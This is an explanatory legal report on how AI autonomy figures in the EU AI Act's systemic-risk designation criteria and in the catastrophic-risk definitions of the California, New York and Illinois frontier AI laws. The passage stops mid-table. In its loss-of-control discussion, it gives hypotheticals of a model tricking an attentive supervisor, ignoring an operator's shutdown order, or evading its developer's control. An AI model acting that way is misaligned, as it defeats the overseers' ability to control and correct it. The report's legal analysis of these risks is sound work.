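# Autonomy in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules and in US state frontier AI laws

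## The laws and the two places where autonomy appears in them

In AI law, autonomy means how far an AI model can act without human direction. EU and US state laws on the most capable models refer to it in different places. The European Union's AI Act lists a model's "level of autonomy" among the criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, may use to put the model under the Act's strictest rules for models. California, New York and Illinois include the idea in their definition of catastrophic risk, part of which covers cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

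### From a model to an agent

All four laws start from the same kind of AI model, which the EU calls a "general-purpose AI model" and the American laws call a "foundation model". California's statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition clearly covers the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not a chess engine.

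On its own, such a model takes an input, usually text, and produces an output. It becomes an agent when someone builds software around it that gives it a goal and a list of tools, with the format for calling each one. The model outputs a call, such as a database query, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches some limit. Because the model retains nothing between runs, developers usually add a memory, which may be just a folder of notes that the agent writes and later reads back.

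An agent's independence depends partly on what the model can do, such as whether it can stay on course for three hundred steps, and partly on how people have set it up. If a company uses an agent to pay its invoices and the software holds every payment until a clerk approves it, the agent does very little alone. If the company turns off the approval step, the same unchanged model pays the bills unsupervised. A law can address either the model's capability or its setup, and one can change without the other.

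None of the four laws defines an agent. In its published answers to questions about the AI Act, the European Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent must take in input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect it. The Commission sees no need for a separate legal category. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model. It usually also has an interface, which makes it an "AI system", the Act's term for the working whole rather than the model inside it. The rules for models and for systems therefore both apply to agents.

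### The four laws

The EU's AI Act is best known for sorting uses of AI into four risk levels, which the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists from banned practices down to minimal or no risk. "High risk" is one of these levels and applies to uses such as software that sorts job applications. "Systemic risk" describes a model and comes from a separate part of the Act, which covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market and sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission supervises compliance through its AI Office, and the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

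California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports.

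New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and an office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, which was still hiring.

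The newest state law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it closely follows the earlier California and New York laws. The act covers the same class of developers as New York's and takes effect on the same day, but in stages. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year start in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which have the same caps as New York's.

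The three state laws are mostly about disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California gives them 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have grounds to reasonably believe one occurred.

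As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. The attempts to override them so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now proposes to preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does.

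### Why the line is training compute

All four laws identify the few models they mainly target by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into producing the model. Article 51 of the EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). The three states set the threshold at 10^26, ten times the EU's.

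These numbers are hard to picture, but a common rule of thumb makes them manageable. For a model that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, training compute is about

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes out at 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU line. Make the model ten times larger, keep the text the same, and it just passes the American one.

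Lawmakers care about capability and use compute as a stand-in for it. SB 53 does not explain this choice, but its text gives good clues. One legislative finding in AGORA's copy refers to tracking the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Training runs of this size are very expensive, so a compute threshold leaves out most companies. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that set the law's scope. The department must consider whether developers can tell before they start training or deploying if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

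Compute does well by these standards. A developer has to budget for it in advance, it is a single number, and an outsider who knows roughly which chips ran for how long can estimate it reasonably well. Autonomy does much worse, because nobody can be sure before training a model how independently it will be able to act, and test results depend on which tools the testers supplied.

This convenience has a drawback. The California legislature acknowledged in another finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Until such legislation passes, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the state law, regardless of its capabilities. The EU threshold is more flexible, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it and can change the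 threshold without going back through the full legislative procedure.

In all three state laws, the training compute total includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, is a standard way to train models for long agentic work, so this training adds to the total. But a developer can also change the software around an existing model to give it more tools, a better memory and much more freedom to act on its own, without adding to its training compute.

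The states also set a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have the heavier duties, which include publishing the framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A smaller developer with a model over the compute threshold must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois name only large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that ignores these duties. The EU's systemic-risk test has no revenue threshold.

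### Scope triggers and elements of harm

A *scope trigger* is a fact that determines whether a law's duties apply at all. A goods vehicle's weight is one example, because driving one over 3.5 tonnes in the EU generally requires a lorry licence, even if the driver is careful and the road is empty.

Many traffic codes make it an offence to leave a car unattended with its engine running. Being unattended is part of what makes the event an offence, though it isn't a property of the car in the way that weight is, since the same car can be attended one minute and unattended the next. If the driver was sitting behind the wheel, there was no offence, however long the engine ran. This reference calls such a fact an *element of harm*, meaning something that must be present before an outcome counts as the kind of harm the law is about.

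All four laws use training compute as a trigger for coverage. Autonomy can count toward coverage only in the EU, where it is one of several criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model. Under the state laws, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it only answers questions, and a smaller model is not, even if it runs a highly independent agent. Autonomy appears in the state laws as an element of harm in the definition of catastrophic risk. A billion-dollar theft carried out by a frontier model falls under the autonomous-conduct part of that definition if no human was meaningfully overseeing the model, but not if a person directed every step.

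The traffic comparison is imperfect because a court uses evidence about a past incident to decide whether a car was unattended, while a developer has to make its judgment in advance. The state laws define catastrophic *risk*, so a developer writing its framework must judge whether its model might someday do serious damage with nobody watching, possibly in software that another company has yet to build.

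### The phrase that sorts nothing

The word "autonomy" first appears in these laws in their definitions of AI, where its use is unrelated to the subject of this report. The EU Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. California's definition of an AI model begins with "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy", and New York uses the same definition. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the California bill repeats those words.

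The reference to varying levels of autonomy sets no minimum that a model must meet. It covers both a spam filter that files messages into a folder and an agent that runs for a week on a company's servers. At most, it excludes software with no independence at all, where a person works every step by hand, and no foundation model is like that.

Illinois's SB 315 covers the same frontier models as the California and New York laws, although its definition of artificial intelligence does not mention autonomy. SB 315 borrows that definition from an earlier state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. In the Illinois General Assembly's published text, the definition refers to a machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs. SB 315 then uses the same threshold as the other two states, 10^26 operations, to identify frontier models.

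## How the EU can designate a model by its autonomy and tools

Autonomy can change a company's obligations under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, unlike under the Act's definition of an AI system. The annex lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider before deciding that the systemic-risk rules apply to an individual model. The fifth includes the model's autonomy and tools.

### The two routes in Article 51

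The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to become a systemic-risk model. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under point (b), a model qualifies if the Commission designates it. To do so, the Commission must decide, taking Annex XIII into account, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a).

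A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to meet point (a). Models trained with less compute aren't presumed to lack those capabilities. If they have them, they also meet point (a), and their providers have the same duty to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* supports this reading in its plain-language summary, which applies the duty to models that meet "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", though the summary isn't legally binding. However, a provider below the threshold has little reason to tell a regulator that its model is among the best in the world. Designation lets the Commission act without waiting for the provider to notify it.

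Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It does this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

The power to add benchmarks could also bring autonomy into point (a). If the Commission added a test of agents to the indicators, a high score would count as evidence of high-impact capabilities without any designation. However, the European Commission's *Recital 111* states that benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", as well as of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A test that covers only software repair might not qualify.

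### What a model has to be equivalent to

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", a definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* prints alongside the recital. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that matches them in June may be well behind by December, even if it hasn't changed.

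The definition of "systemic risk" builds on this definition. A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies and products that build on the model. A serious danger unrelated to high-impact capabilities is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act.

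Recital 111 treats a model with high-impact capabilities as one that presents systemic risks, because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. So the Commission probably doesn't have to prove separately that a particular disaster is likely.

Recital 111 is less helpful on the word "equivalent", because its comparison differs from the one in Article 51. Article 51 requires a designated model to have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), which are defined by reference to the most advanced models. The recital instead refers to capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", which covers any model above 10^25 operations. These two groups of models were nearly the same when the threshold was new, but they diverge as developers use more compute for training. If the best models use fifty times the threshold, a model can match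 the weakest model above the threshold and still be far less capable than the best.

EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but don't let them override it, which favours the comparison with the most advanced models. In its published answers to questions, the European Commission also describes designation as a way to capture models with "an impact equivalent to the most advanced models". The best argument for the other reading is that the law presumes a model just over the threshold has high-impact capabilities unless its provider proves otherwise, so a smaller model that performs equally well has equivalent capabilities. This reading gives the Commission a fixed standard that becomes easier to meet every year, because better training methods let smaller models catch up with older, larger ones.

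### The seven criteria, and the wording of point (e)

The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Annex XIII in full. Its criteria, in shortened form, are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in operations or as estimated from the cost, time or energy of training;
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each;
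- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and its tools;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The Commission "shall take into account" these criteria, so it must consider all of them. But the annex doesn't weight them or say how many a model must meet, and Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". Under point (f), the only one with a figure, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that figure doesn't by itself decide whether the model is designated.

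Point (e) begins with "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model" and introduces the rest with the words "including considering". Read literally, this means the Commission considers autonomy as part of test results, so a provider's advertisement for a "fully autonomous" assistant would count for little unless tests supported it. Recital 111 is worded more loosely and lists autonomy and tools next to training data and user numbers, as if each were a separate criterion. The difference would matter if the Commission knew a lot about how customers were using a model but had no good test of it.

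Before autonomy, point (e) lists the number of tasks that a model can do without additional training and its ability to learn new ones. Both concern breadth, and an excellent agent for one kind of work may do poorly on them. Point (e) can therefore count both for and against designating the same model.

The annex next lists a model's "level of autonomy" but gives no scale for measuring it. Autonomy could mean the length of the tasks that a model completes, the number of steps it takes between human instructions, or how well it recovers from its own mistakes. Researchers have tests for several of these, but the tests may rank models differently. For example, one model might finish an eight-hour job if a person answers two questions along the way, while another manages only one-hour jobs but never needs to ask. The annex doesn't indicate which has the higher level of autonomy. It also sets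 no minimum level, so no test score obliges the Commission to designate a model or protects a provider from designation.

The annex pairs autonomy with "scalability" but doesn't define scalability. The term may mean that a model improves when it gets more compute, or that a company can run thousands of copies at once. The second meaning fits the context better, because more autonomous copies need less supervision, which makes it easier to run many at once.

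The last phrase, "the tools it has access to", is the hardest to apply to a model. Tools are part of the software around the model, so the same model may have forty in one product and none in another. The annex doesn't specify which tools count. The Commission could consider those in the provider's own product, those that testers supplied, or those that any customer could attach. If anyone can download the model's parameters, this last group is practically unlimited. A provider can also quickly remove a tool from its product, but it can't reduce the compute already used to train the model.

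Recital 110 also refers to autonomy, but as an influence on systemic risks. According to a draft of the recital printed in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Other influences listed in the draft include "the degree of autonomy of the model", its access to tools and the potential to remove its guardrails. The draft also lists dangers such as offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

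The recital describes autonomy as something that increases risk, while the annex uses it as evidence of whether a model is equivalent to the leading ones. A mediocre model with a lot of autonomy and many tools could do considerable damage, which the recital's reasoning would cover. But it would still be hard to designate, because designation depends on capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models, and more autonomy wouldn't make it equivalent.

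### From notification to designation

Under Article 52, the provider of a model that meets point (a) must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished. The provider may include arguments in the notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments as insufficient, the model remains a systemic-risk model.

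A provider whose model is just over the threshold might cite the model's limited autonomy in its rebuttal, for instance by showing that the model fails every agent test and comes without tools. Article 52 doesn't tie the rebuttal to Annex XIII, but it doesn't prevent the provider from using the same evidence. The argument would need to be strong, because the provider carries the burden of proof and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few rebuttals should succeed.

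The Commission has two powers over a model that nobody has notified. It can designate a model that should have been notified, which, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, covers models that were previously unknown to it or that a provider failed to report. Under Article 52(4), it can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include autonomy. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

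The implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) require an alert to give reasons and to have the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, according to *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 52(4), however, refers only to alerts about a concrete risk.

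If the panel could not name a particular danger from a small model that is remarkably good at working alone, an alert about that model would be valid under Article 90 but wouldn't be the kind that Article 52(4) mentions. This probably makes no practical difference, since the Commission can read the alert and then act on its own initiative. Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, a year after the classification rules began to apply.

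Article 52 gives a provider fewer rights when the Commission designates its model than when the model crosses the compute threshold. The rebuttal described above is available only for models that meet point (a). The provider of a designated model can instead request a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. General EU law partly makes up for these limits, because an EU authority must hear a company before taking an individual measure against it, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

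The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Designation makes the provider subject to Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The provider must evaluate the model under standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model adequately against cyberattack. These duties are the same whatever the reason for the designation. A provider whose model was designated for its autonomy has no special duty to limit that autonomy or to put a person in charge of the model, although its risk assessment should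 cover autonomy.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. It could use this power to define autonomy, choose a test for it or set a minimum score. It does not have to amend the annex, whereas it "shall" amend the threshold when necessary. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 52.

### How autonomy entered the text in 2023

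The criteria came late in the drafting of the Act. According to the legal commentary *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by its uses, with strict rules for an estimated 5 to 15 percent of applications. Foundation models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can have both harmless and high-risk uses. The Parliament responded with requirements for all foundation models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred rules for general-purpose systems that companies might put to high-risk uses. In 2023 the two had to agree on one text with the Commission, in negotiations known as trilogues.

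The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, already contained the basic structure. It proposed extra duties for "very capable" foundation models, defined as those whose capabilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. The note said that no tools yet existed to predict or measure such capabilities, so it proposed training compute as a proxy. It suggested a threshold based on the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, a presumption that providers could rebut, and a power to include a model below the threshold "exceptionally", notably after a warning from scientists.

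The October note suggested a more future-proof definition based on the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. Autonomy was not one of its criteria. Another part of the note discusses guardrails against "misuse or autonomous use" of widely used systems to produce illegal or harmful output. The figure of 10,000 business users also comes from that part, where it was still in square brackets.

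The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reported that a deal seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October and that the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023) reported that some thirty groups from Europe's digital industry wrote to the negotiators on 23 November that the idea of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof". Their criticism about measurement had merit and was already partly conceded in the October note.

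On 28 November a Council of the European Union note, with the same title as October's, set out draft articles and the first version of the annex. The annex had three entries: the number of parameters or the quality or size of the data, the cost of training, and "performance benchmarks". It did not mention autonomy or tools. The compute threshold was 10^26, which the American states later adopted.

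Eight days later, on 6 December, the draft *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* lowered the threshold to 10^25 and expanded the annex to roughly its present form. The entry on benchmarks now included the model's "degree of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Neither document records who proposed these words or why. The December draft shows signs of haste, with a stray item number in the middle of the annex and an unclosed bracket.

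One of these slips helps in interpreting point (e). In the December draft, a "the" is missing its noun and is followed by a bracket that begins "i.e." and contains the items on the number of tasks and on adaptability. Somebody seems to have deleted a word such as "generality" and left its explanation behind. Autonomy and tools come after the bracket, so the drafters apparently saw them as separate considerations rather than further examples of the missing word.

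The drafts also explain why the enacted Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model with an "impact" equivalent to that in point (a), even though point (a) covers only capabilities. In the November draft, wide reach was a separate ground for classification under point (b), and the Commission's decision came third, so "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)" referred to the two grounds before it. The December draft moved reach into the annex and the decision up into point (b), but kept the old cross-reference, so point (b) referred to itself. A later edit removed the reference to (b) but left the word "impact", which no longer matched anything in the points cited. Reach still counts toward designation through the annex, but Article 51 now sets no threshold for it.

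The negotiators reached a political agreement at the trilogue of 6 to 8 December. In January 2024, a Council of the European Union note explained the agreement to the member states. The 10^25 threshold was higher than the Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The note's examples of the annex criteria were parameters, data, types of input and output, and business users. It didn't mention autonomy, which suggests that few governments saw it as an important part of the agreement, though a list of examples is weak evidence for this.

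The version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February, reproduced as *Annex IXc* (2024), still had "degree of autonomy", but the final Act has "level". The January note had allowed for changes by the lawyer-linguists who edit EU legislation, so they probably made this one, and it probably has no legal significance.

### A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 4 × 10^24, operations. This is 40 percent of the EU threshold and 4 percent of the threshold in the US state laws, so the state laws don't cover the model.

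The company sells the model as an agent with a web browser, a command line and access to customers' email. On a respected test of long computer tasks, it completes 70 percent without help. The best models complete 85 percent, and several models trained with just over 10^25 operations complete about 50 percent. On general tests of knowledge, languages and reasoning, the new model is average for its size.

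The company has not notified the Commission, because it doesn't think that its model matches the most advanced ones. The AI Office notices the test results and starts to work through Annex XIII:

| Criterion | The model in the example | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 40 billion | Weakens it |
| (b) Data | 17 trillion tokens | Neutral or slightly helpful |
| (c) Compute | 4 × 10^24 operations | Weakens it |
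| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Neutral |
| (e) Evaluations, autonomy, tools | Very strong as an agent, average elsewhere; three powerful tools | Strengthens it, with reservations |
| (f) Market reach | 3,000 business users in the EU | No presumption |
| (g) End-users | 200,000 | Unclear, since the annex gives no scale |

The case for designation depends almost entirely on point (e). The Commission would first have to show that the test measures something real, by repeating it or finding similar results elsewhere. It would then have to justify which models it uses for comparison. The model's score of 70 percent is good evidence if it only needs to equal models just above the threshold, which score 50 percent. If it needs to equal the most advanced models, which score 85 percent, it falls short, and the Commission would have to argue that "equivalent" allows some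 gap.

It would also need to address the model's average scores on everything else. The most promising answer is that the ability to work alone multiplies the effect of a model's other skills. A model with ordinary knowledge of computer security that can try ten thousand attacks without supervision may have as much impact as a more knowledgeable one that stops after each step. The list of dangers in the draft of recital 110 partly supports this argument, and evidence of a concrete risk would strengthen it a lot.

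The provider could reply that the 70 percent result is due to its software, not its model, since the same model completes only 35 percent with a basic setup and no browser. This is a good technical point, but it is weaker as a legal argument because the annex expressly includes the tools that a model has access to. It would be stronger if the testers had supplied tools that no customer can get.

The provider's better defence is probably that the model lacks breadth. Point (e) includes the number of tasks and the ability to learn new ones, and "high-impact capabilities" refers to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider could argue that one outstanding skill doesn't make its model equivalent to those, and that the model has too few users to have an equivalent impact. On these facts, the provider would have a fair chance in court if the Commission relied on the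 agent test alone. The Commission's case would look much stronger if the model also came close to the leading models in, say, programming and cyber operations.

Suppose the Commission designates the model anyway. Six months later, the leading models complete 97 percent of the test, and the company asks for reassessment. Its competitors' progress is an objective, new reason that has arisen since the decision. If the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models, the company now has a strong case for ending the designation, even though its own agent is as capable as before. The designation can stand if the comparison is instead with models above the threshold, until the Commission raises that threshold.

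## How the state laws define catastrophic risk

In the California, New York and Illinois laws, a model's autonomy matters only as part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". Unlike in the EU, no official in these states can designate an unusually autonomous model to bring it under the law. The definition first became law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the other two states adopted it.

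The definition is one long sentence with six parts, and a risk has to meet all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity will materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
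- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

### The risk and the developer's part in it

None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision. The laws set no probability threshold for either term. If one developer put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 50,000, neither could tell from the text alone whether the risk was material. Even a small probability may be material when the potential harm is this large.

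The list of activities covers most of what a developer does with a model. It presumably includes storage because someone could steal the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and Illinois adds research to that exception. A disaster during such testing could still come under "development".

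The list doesn't include a customer's conduct. If a customer's agent does the damage, the developer is connected to it through the earlier decision to deploy the model. But the customer usually decides how closely anyone supervises the agent, so the size of the developer's catastrophic risk can depend on other companies' choices.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The contribution must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only or main cause. For example, a company's release of a model may materially contribute to bank robberies committed with it, even though the criminal who used the model is more to blame.

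### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

The most natural reading adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough to meet the casualty threshold. The damage threshold is separate, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", which includes bank balances and probably data. All three laws exclude losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack costs a company $200 million to repair and its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $200 million counts. The laws don't make clear whether lost income is a loss of property. For example, a week-long shutdown of a port could cost businesses more than $1 billion without anything being damaged or taken.

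"Single incident" isn't defined either. The phrase comes straight after the property threshold, so a lawyer could argue that it applies only to property and not to deaths. This reading doesn't work well, because the list of three kinds of model behaviour is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and deaths would count whatever the model had done.

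The single-incident requirement leaves out harm that builds up slowly. An agent that seriously injures two people a month in unrelated accidents will have injured more than 50 after a little over two years, but no single accident will have come close to that number.

### Three kinds of model behaviour

Expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts no matter how closely people direct the model, even if someone reads every answer and types every follow-up question.

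Oversight matters only in the autonomous-conduct clause, which covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must also be either a cyberattack, which none of the laws defines, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The comparison to a human is needed because criminal law applies to people and companies, so a model can't legally commit theft.

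These crimes depend on a state of mind as well as an act, so a clerk who sends a billion dollars to the wrong account by mistake isn't a thief. But the clause doesn't specify what the imaginary human is supposed to have intended. A court could infer intent from the model's behaviour, such as forging a document to get a payment through. This is probably the most workable approach, but it works less well when a model takes money because it has misread a spreadsheet.

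The list of crimes is also short. Suppose an unsupervised agent runs a chemical plant carelessly and causes a leak that kills 60 people. A human who did this would more likely be guilty of manslaughter than murder, and the leak isn't a cyberattack, so the clause probably doesn't apply. Arson and vandalism aren't on the list either, so the clause covers an agent that destroys property mainly when it does so through a cyberattack.

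The loss-of-control clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evading either the developer or the user is enough, and the clause can apply even if the model commits no crime and is being supervised. A model that tricks an attentive supervisor has evaded control. The chemical plant agent would also fall under this clause if, for example, it had ignored an operator's order to shut down. An agent that spends a week emptying bank accounts on a criminal customer's orders, however, may fall under the autonomous-conduct clause without evading its user's control.

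### The exclusions

The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matters most for weapons and has little effect on the autonomous-conduct clause, which concerns a model's actions rather than the information it outputs.

Risks from lawful federal government activity are also excluded, so a lawful military cyber operation that uses a frontier model doesn't count no matter how much damage it does.

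The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This test is about the model's contribution, whereas the main definition is about the developer's. An agent always runs inside other software, so whether the model materially contributed will often be in question. Suppose a bank's payment system has a fault that sends every transfer twice. The exclusion should apply if the model only wrote the emails announcing the transfers, but not if it found the fault and exploited it.

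### What the definition does

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers have to write about and report. The law doesn't prohibit catastrophic risk or set a limit on how much is acceptable.

A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, and how it uses outside assessors. When the company deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments and their results. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

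Companies largely decide what these disclosures contain. According to the California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no standards for them and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. None of the documents has to cover a danger outside the definition, such as an agent that defrauds thousands of people of small sums in separate incidents.

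SB 53 takes this light touch because it is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims.

The definition doesn't make developers liable for the harm itself. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. A developer that avoided these violations would owe no penalty under the act even if its model had contributed to a thousand deaths.

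Victims have to rely on other law, such as negligence. All three acts preserve duties and remedies under other law, and New York's and Illinois's expressly create no private right to sue over violations. New York's act also leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, according to the New York State Senate text. In California, only the Attorney General can recover the civil penalty, though employees can sue over retaliation for reporting certain dangers. A published framework might help a victim's lawyer, because it records which dangers the company foresaw.

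California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions that set SB 53's scope each year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature can change that definition at any time, but no agency has to check whether it is still adequate.

### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which all three laws describe in the same way:

| Incident | Harm required | Refers to catastrophic risk? |
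|---|---|---|
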